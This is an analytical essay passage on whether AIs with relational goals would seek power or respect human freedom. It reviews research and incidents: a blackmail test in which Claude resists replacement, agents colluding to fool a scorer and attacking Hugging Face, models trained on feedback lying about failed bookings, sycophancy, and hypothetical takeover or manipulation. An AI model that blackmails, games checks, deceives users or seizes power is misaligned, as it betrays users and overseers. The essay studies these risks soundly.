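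One reader objected that people also choose ideas by results, yet their social instincts usually stop them from becoming ruthless. A model that could imitate how people make discoveries might also imitate their restraint. The reader also noted that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning (training by reward), which makes it harder to attribute nearly all of models' abilities to imitation. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating what a person knows today, or would know after a month's study, but not at imitating how that person learns.

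A critic of Amodei's essay went further than Byrnes. The critic argued that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, games and biology, and that present models don't seek power because they are still too weak. On this view, an AI that didn't seek power in some form would not be strong enough for the most ambitious jobs. Even if someone built a strong enough AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

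Another reader defended Amodei with the example of a model that writes programs. The model might predict that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a program, and still write the program, because its training shaped it to write code, not to do whatever makes finished code most likely. People are often like this too, as Thorstad is about robbing banks. The critic replied that such systems may well exist for a while, but systems that do whatever makes their goals most likely to be achieved would still have an advantage.

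### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Turner has also argued that whether an AI would pursue power depends on its psychology as well as on the world. By psychology he means anything that affects how the AI chooses its actions. He thinks assumptions about it are needed both for his own theorems, which concern what would be useful for most goals, and for a different claim made by some people who worry about AI, that most plans for achieving something very difficult would be dangerous if anybody carried them out.

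Suppose the most reliable plan for a project involves deceiving the people in charge and works 90% of the time, while the best honest plan works 80% of the time. Turner calls this difference of ten percentage points the *alignment tax*. Its size depends on the world, but whether an AI would accept the lower success rate to stay honest depends on the AI. If no honest plan could work at all, the danger would come from attempting the project.

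One reader of Turner's argument thought counting plans might still give a good first guess. If someone slides a door shut between two equal containers of gas, one side will almost never end up with more than 55% of the particles, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that opened and closed the door at exactly the right moments could produce such an uneven split, but people don't shut doors that way. The reader wasn't sure that AI was like the gas, and claimed only that Turner hadn't ruled it out.

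Developers use text prediction, ratings and tests to select some tendencies over others, so we shouldn't expect the resulting AI to be a random draw from all possible agents. But Turner's argument doesn't show whether developers are selecting the right tendencies, so someone could accept it and still agree with Byrnes about what training will produce.

### Machines without selfish drives

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people who fear AI are mostly projecting. In an essay for the website Human Progress, he argues that living things want to survive because evolution eliminated those that didn't. Developers choose which AI systems to keep, so he compares AI to domestic animals that people have bred to be friendly and obedient. A chess program plays to win, but it doesn't resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate.

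Russell's coffee-fetching agent was meant to show that an AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a drive to survive, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. Boudry replies that the argument works only if the agent's goal persists in all circumstances, and that designers should instead give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time.

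That is sensible advice, but designers can't be sure that training will give a model the goals they intend. If a model practises long projects and is rewarded only for finishing them, it may learn to treat every interruption as an obstacle. Boudry describes the goals designers should aim for, but doesn't show that ratings and tests would produce them.

His argument also removes some reasons for optimism. He says people pursue status and friendship, among other things, because these helped our ancestors reproduce. If AI systems lack a lust for power because they did not evolve, they may not want friends either, for the same reason. The restraint he expects would then have to come from the limits on their goals, not from caring whether anyone responds to them freely.

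Boudry discusses a well-known test in which Claude handled email at a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story whose details all suggested blackmail. If so, the threat is evidence of the role Claude was playing, not of a lasting wish to survive. He still wouldn't give such a system unrestricted access to his email, because a model that is only playing a blackmailer could send a real threat.

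But if people made AI systems compete for survival without supervision, or if systems escaped and copied themselves, he would expect selection to produce the drives he thinks they now lack.

### Choosing between five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what AI models prefer. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference.

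They then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their model, the value of each outcome varies around an average $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The chance of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

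The larger models had consistent preferences. Random choices between each pair of three options would form a cycle, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, a quarter of the time. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

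The researchers also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI, and whether that power was coercive. More capable models tended to disfavour coercive power, though a few still favoured it. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. This is roughly what one would hope for in an agent that wants friends. But more capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, and some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, valued ten American lives about as much as one Japanese life.

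A model can give consistent answers that don't come from its own goals, just as a good actor could answer every question as Iago would. The models may have learned from ratings that people dislike AI systems that favour coercion, and choosing "B" has no consequences for the model. Mazeika and colleagues say their main method measures stated preferences. Their painting question comes closer to a decision, but the fire was hypothetical.

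The method can't settle whether a model's goals are relational either, even though that question is about states of the world. A man who wants to be loved freely would consistently prefer the outcome "she loves me and could safely leave" to "she obeys me because she is afraid". Researchers could add pairs like that to the list, but they would learn only which answer a model gives, not whether it would give up anything to get a freely given response.

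### The values Claude expresses at work

A second study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), looked at what a model does for its users. It started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. Another copy of Claude then listed the values that each answer seemed to express, whether or not the answer stated them. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations.

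The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. None of the ten most common was about being liked, respected or in control. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3% of conversations, usually when the user seemed to want help that Anthropic's rules forbid.

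These are the values of a good employee, but a good employee can have almost any terminal goal. People who want money and people who want to be useful both try to be thorough. Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence an answer, and they make no claims about what the model is like inside. They work for Anthropic and used its models to sort the answers, so the results need independent checking.

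The values Claude expressed also varied with the user and the topic. It tended to stress authenticity to users who stressed authenticity, and healthy boundaries to people who asked about relationships. Adapting this way is agreeable, and perhaps wise, but it doesn't show what goals Claude has.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

An incident in July 2026 shows much more about behaviour. OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks. The task designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what investigators from the evaluation organisation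 METR found at OpenAI.

The agents mainly seemed to want a passing score. METR concluded that the agents' attack was mainly meant to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks many of them already thought impossible. They could already produce the correct answers by a forbidden route, and the scorer would have accepted them. But the agents wrongly believed it would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to make cheating seem legitimate. Nero likewise wanted the judges to declare him the winner whether or not he had won.

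In the cases METR saw where agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they were always trying to fool the scorer rather than people, so they were not obviously seeking anyone's approval. Getting a pass recorded is a goal about the state of the world, and the agents behaved as though controlling other people's computers would help them achieve it. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point about passing an ethics exam.

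Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might help the others, and METR thinks they had a general inclination to help their "peers". This counts against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. However, many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and others sometimes used this to persuade them to volunteer, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

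The agents' willingness to take these risks partly supports Boudry. Evolved creatures fight to stay alive, whereas some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs for the sake of the group. But their unselfishness did not help Hugging Face. Helping peers cheat is in a way a generous goal, and agents can use force to pursue it.

The incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and those that met on the message board had usually gone looking for a way to cheat. It also doesn't show which part of training was responsible. A long history of reward for passed tests would fit what happened, and one researcher mentioned that the agents had in some cases practised working together, which might explain their helpfulness. METR did not investigate either possibility. Its staff also relied on an AI model to read most of the transcripts,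 and that model was one of the two known to have taken part.

Researchers could test whether these agents wanted the score or wanted to help their peers by telling an agent that nobody would record its result. An agent that wanted the score should give up, while one that wanted to help its peers might carry on as long as their scores still counted. METR's investigators could not run this test because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that METR had no access to.

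## Would an AI with relational goals leave people free?

If training did produce an AI that wanted friendship or respect, it would have a reason not to threaten the people it wanted these from, since forced friendship or respect would not satisfy it. But that reason might not protect people well. The AI might settle for signs of friendship, alter people until they liked it, or find better friends than humans.

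### Signs of approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not say how much each change contributed. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

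In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a company still has to measure long-term satisfaction, and an AI could raise it by making people easier to satisfy.

People may like flattery even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those whose model took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. Some participants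 called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". The experiments did not test whether training on ratings makes models sycophantic.

Training on people's ratings is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that, in theory, RLHF would make the problem worse when sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and 30% of the model's answers go along with it. Training for high scores will make the model go along with the mistake more often if 50% of its highest-scoring answers do, and less often if only 20% do.

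Ratings seem to be only part of the cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after training on preferences. That later training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

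In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two behaviours with different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text were already influenced by a claim in the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their own answer when somebody objected to it. Every version with later training gave in more often.

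Both groups studied small models, so their results may not apply to GPT-4o. But the results do show that a model can flatter people because it learned to imitate human writing, which makes its flattery weak evidence that it wants to be liked.

Training on users' feedback can also teach a model to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model on feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

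In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while still giving the other 98% proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not get worse.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. When the researchers let a model trained as a therapist reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. So an AI could manipulate people while calling it friendship. The researchers simulated all the users and deliberately made some of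 them gullible, so the experiment shows that such training can teach these behaviors but doesn't measure how often it does.

A traveller who wrongly believes that an AI has booked her trip gives it a thumbs-up freely and sincerely, but she would not have done so if she had known the truth. The AI has what it wanted if its goal was to get a thumbs-up, but not if its goal was for her to approve of its work.

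Current models are like Hiero's courtiers, because people have power over them and reward them for being pleasant. A much more powerful AI that wanted high ratings wouldn't have to please anyone. It could threaten the people who rate it, or enter the ratings itself and stop anyone from correcting them.

### Love made to order

An AI that wanted real affection would not be content with ratings, but it might still interfere with people's minds. Suppose it gives a woman a drug that makes her love the AI. Her love is sincere, nobody is threatening her, and she could leave without penalty, but she never wants to. If a free response is one that a person could have withheld without penalty, it is hard to say whether her love is free.

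Philosophers have discussed similar cases, though mostly to decide when people are to blame for what they do. Harry Frankfurt thought that people are responsible for their actions to the extent that they identify with the motives behind them. In a passage quoted in *Moral Responsibility*, he adds that it doesn't matter how they came to identify with those motives.

Alfred Mele disagrees. In his example, manipulators give Sally, a very kind woman, the values of Chuck, a murderer, overnight. She then kills a man and fully endorses doing it at the time. Mele thinks Chuck is responsible for his killing but Sally isn't for hers, because of how she got her values. Many philosophers share that reaction, but *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) argues that such cases have not discredited Frankfurt's view.

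If we apply Frankfurt's view to love, the drugged woman's love is her own as long as she wholeheartedly stands behind it. On Mele's view, it matters that the AI bypassed her judgement. Someone could also agree with Frankfurt about blame but not about love.

Real drugs that might strengthen love have led to a closer debate. Sven Nyholm made a sceptical argument about them in "Love Troubles". As Hichem Naar summarises it in *Real‐World Love Drugs*, we want, for its own sake, to be at the origin of other people's love for us, and we are not if a drug is responsible for their attachment. Naar replies that a drug could help love to form or last without replacing us as its origin. A later contributor thought the two men had different uses of the drug in mind.

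Suppose two exhausted parents agree to take a drug that calms them enough to enjoy each other's company again. They still love each other for the old reasons. If a man slips the drug into a stranger's coffee and she becomes attached to him, her attachment has nothing to do with what he is like, and the same dose might have made her love his brother. In *The medicalization of love*, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu reply to critics of such drugs and end by calling for careful regulation.

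Like the man who knew a woman's tastes perfectly, an AI might be able to win someone over just by talking to them, without a drug. For ten years, it could choose each remark to make them a little fonder of it. It is hard to say at what point such control becomes too great.

To predict what the AI would do, we need to know whether its goal resembles Frankfurt's view or Mele's, but not which view is right. If any love that the lover endorses would satisfy its goal, the AI has a reason to reshape people's minds, and it could honestly believe that it had left them free. We can learn little about this from human restraint, because no suitor has ever been able to rewrite someone's values overnight.

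### Friends who are not human

Relational goals require a response from somebody, but not necessarily from a human. An AI that wanted clever friends might prefer other AIs, which would answer at once and at any hour. It might then treat humans as Caesar treated the Gauls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took risks for their "peers" but not for the company.

An AI might also create its own friends. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe. She creates a fertilised egg because she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. If we think Ernie isn't responsible for it, we have to explain how he differs from anyone else in a deterministic universe, apart from somebody having planned his life. Mele uses the case to challenge the view that people could be responsible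 in such a universe, and other philosophers think they can answer him.

An AI could create its friends much as Diana creates Ernie, by considering a million possible minds and creating only those that would grow fond of it. Unlike Sally, these minds couldn't complain that somebody replaced their values, because they never had any others. They might also be free to leave. If their affection is as good as anyone's, an AI that wants friends can have plenty of them without leaving any humans free.

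An AI with relational goals might even have a reason to take resources that humans need. Suppose the AI wants as many friends as possible, and the resources that keep one person alive could run a thousand artificial friends. By letting that person die and using the resources this way, the AI would lose at most one friend and gain a thousand.

Human friendship isn't usually like this. A woman whose friend has died doesn't think that making two new friends more than makes up for the loss, because nobody else can take his place. An AI that cared about people in this way would have a strong reason not to replace them. But that reason would protect only the people the AI already cared about, and it might never meet most of the world's population.

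### Acting as a friend would

Each of these dangers arises because the AI treats friendship, or the appearance of it, as an outcome to achieve by whatever means work. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott asked whether the usual arguments about power would apply to an AI that tried to embody a trait, such as being a loyal friend, instead of trying to achieve an outcome.

He compares two ways training could go slightly wrong. If developers try to build an AI that maximises human flourishing, they might get one that maximises something subtly different, and its best plan might begin with taking over the world. But if they try to build a loyal friend and get something slightly different, it is much less obvious why that AI would try to take over the world.

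MacDermott's AI would still make plans, but it would make them in the service of being a good friend, as people do when they organise a friend's birthday party. An AI that maximised loyal friendship would betray one friend today if what it gained let it be loyal to ten others next year. MacDermott's AI might refuse, because a loyal friend doesn't betray people. He admits that he doesn't know how to define this difference precisely, and he doesn't assume that we would admire the AI's traits.

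One reader objected that more power would generally help an AI act virtuously. Even an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others could gain a great deal of power and enforce equality on everyone. Someone replied that the AI would just take the virtuous action and not try to maximise virtue, but this raised the question of how anyone could build an AI that way.

MacDermott thought that question was central. He could imagine his AI working hard now so that it could embody the virtue better later, or embodying the virtue now and accepting that it would be less able to do so later. People do both. One man may neglect his friends for ten years to earn enough money to be generous to them, while another may turn down a job so that he can see them on Fridays.

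The example about equality seems weaker on closer inspection. An AI could make people equal to one another by ruling them all, but it would have to give up being their equal partner while it ruled. It might still choose to rule, because it might regard its rule as temporary, as many human rulers have.

Another critic thought MacDermott had hidden most of the difficulty in the words "in service of". If we knew how to keep a powerful planner within the limits of friendship, we could probably use the same method to keep it within the limits of any task. The critic granted that an AI with easy, limited tasks has no reason to take over the world. But people will want AI to do very hard things, such as preventing other AIs from taking over, and gaining enormous power may be the easiest way to do them.

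MacDermott answered that a task done for the sake of a virtue might come with limits on which actions the AI considers. Someone who organises a party for a friend doesn't consider robbing a bank to pay for it. The critic replied that the same would be true of any task done for the sake of a larger goal. MacDermott agreed that he needed to explain in more detail how such an AI would work and how it might come about.

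A third reader doubted that any general method can turn intelligence into virtuous action. An AI with a goal can predict the results of each action and choose the one with the best results, but nobody has offered a comparable rule for loyalty. Programmers could try to write a separate response for every situation a friend might face, and the program wouldn't seek power, but they would never finish. Imitating considerate people may be a partial answer, though Byrnes doubts that imitation can take AI very far.

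Loyalty also has a drawback that doesn't depend on any of this. A loyal friend of a would-be dictator might help him take power, and a loyal AI could do the same without wanting any power for itself.

### An AI that loves everyone

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposes giving an AI the goal of loving humanity. He wants to avoid what Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI achieves a goal literally but not in the way people meant. An AI told to maximise human happiness, for example, might put electrodes in everyone's brain. Prinzing would leave the AI to learn what love involves, partly by studying people who love one another. By love he means the kind found between close friends and relatives, and compassion for people in need, not romance.

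Prinzing cites a study in which people found it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but isn't invested in her well-being for her own sake. Love of this kind is not a relational goal, because an AI could be invested in a woman's well-being whether or not she liked the AI. It would have no reason to drug her into loving it or to replace her with somebody more affectionate.

Prinzing also doesn't think that love means maximising anything. Someone who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five other people could not plausibly say they had loved him. Prinzing expects a loving AI to be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of a good life on people, because autonomy is an important part of well-being.

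Prinzing points out that love doesn't always mean giving people what they want. If Bea wants a house by the sea and Abe thinks it would be bad for her, Abe's love may not lead him to buy it. An AI that understood Bea's interests much better than she did would have many more occasions to overrule her, and far more power to do so. Her freedom would depend on how much weight the AI gave to letting her make her own mistakes.

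The AI would also have to decide whom to love. Prinzing is inclined to say that it should love all persons, and perhaps work out for itself who counts as one. He worries that an AI that also loved fetuses and animals might stop people from having abortions and eating meat, which could be a wrongful imposition.

Because the AI would love everyone equally, it would not harm one person to satisfy another's hatred, as a dictator's loyal friend might. If two people each demanded that it take sides, Prinzing suspects it would withdraw from both and hope they made up. He notes that people would have strong incentives to stay close to such a useful being, and so not to be too hostile to one another, which he thinks may be an added benefit.

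The AI's help may also threaten people's freedom. If only the AI can cure a man's cancer, losing its friendship is a severe penalty. He might then be polite to his neighbours and affectionate towards the AI because he needs the cure, much like a woman who stays affectionate to keep her home. The AI could avoid this by treating his cancer no matter how badly he behaved, as a good hospital would.

Prinzing sets aside the problem of getting concepts such as love into a machine, and writes as though designers could then give an AI a goal by instructing it. With present training, they might get an AI that acted lovingly only while they were checking.

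### What the goal would have to be like

A relational goal would give an AI a strong reason to leave people free only if it met three conditions:

1. It concerns the responses of all existing people, and neither other AIs nor newly made minds can take their place.
2. It counts a response only if the person came to it through her own judgement, without threats, lies or tampering, and can withhold it without losing anything she needs.
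3. It matters more to the AI than whatever it could gain by controlling people, or it sets limits that the AI will not trade away.

The first condition is demanding. Most people may not want an AI for a friend, and one that wanted to be friends with everyone could be a serious nuisance. It would have to accept a refusal and leave the person alone. Prinzing's kind of love is better suited to this, because the AI could keep caring about people who wanted nothing to do with it.

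The second condition is hard to state exactly, especially for children. An AI that teaches a six-year-old will shape her judgement as well as her feelings, so it can't find out what she would have thought without its influence. Human teachers have the same problem, but a child usually has several of them, along with parents and friends who disagree with one another. If one AI taught every child in the country, it could make itself popular without lying.

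How much weight the goal needs depends on the other two conditions. The queen who wanted a canal would spare strangers much more readily if she also wanted their love. But if she were content with love she had produced by tampering with people's minds, she could control the whole country without losing any of that love, so her desire for it, however strong, would give her no reason to leave anyone free.
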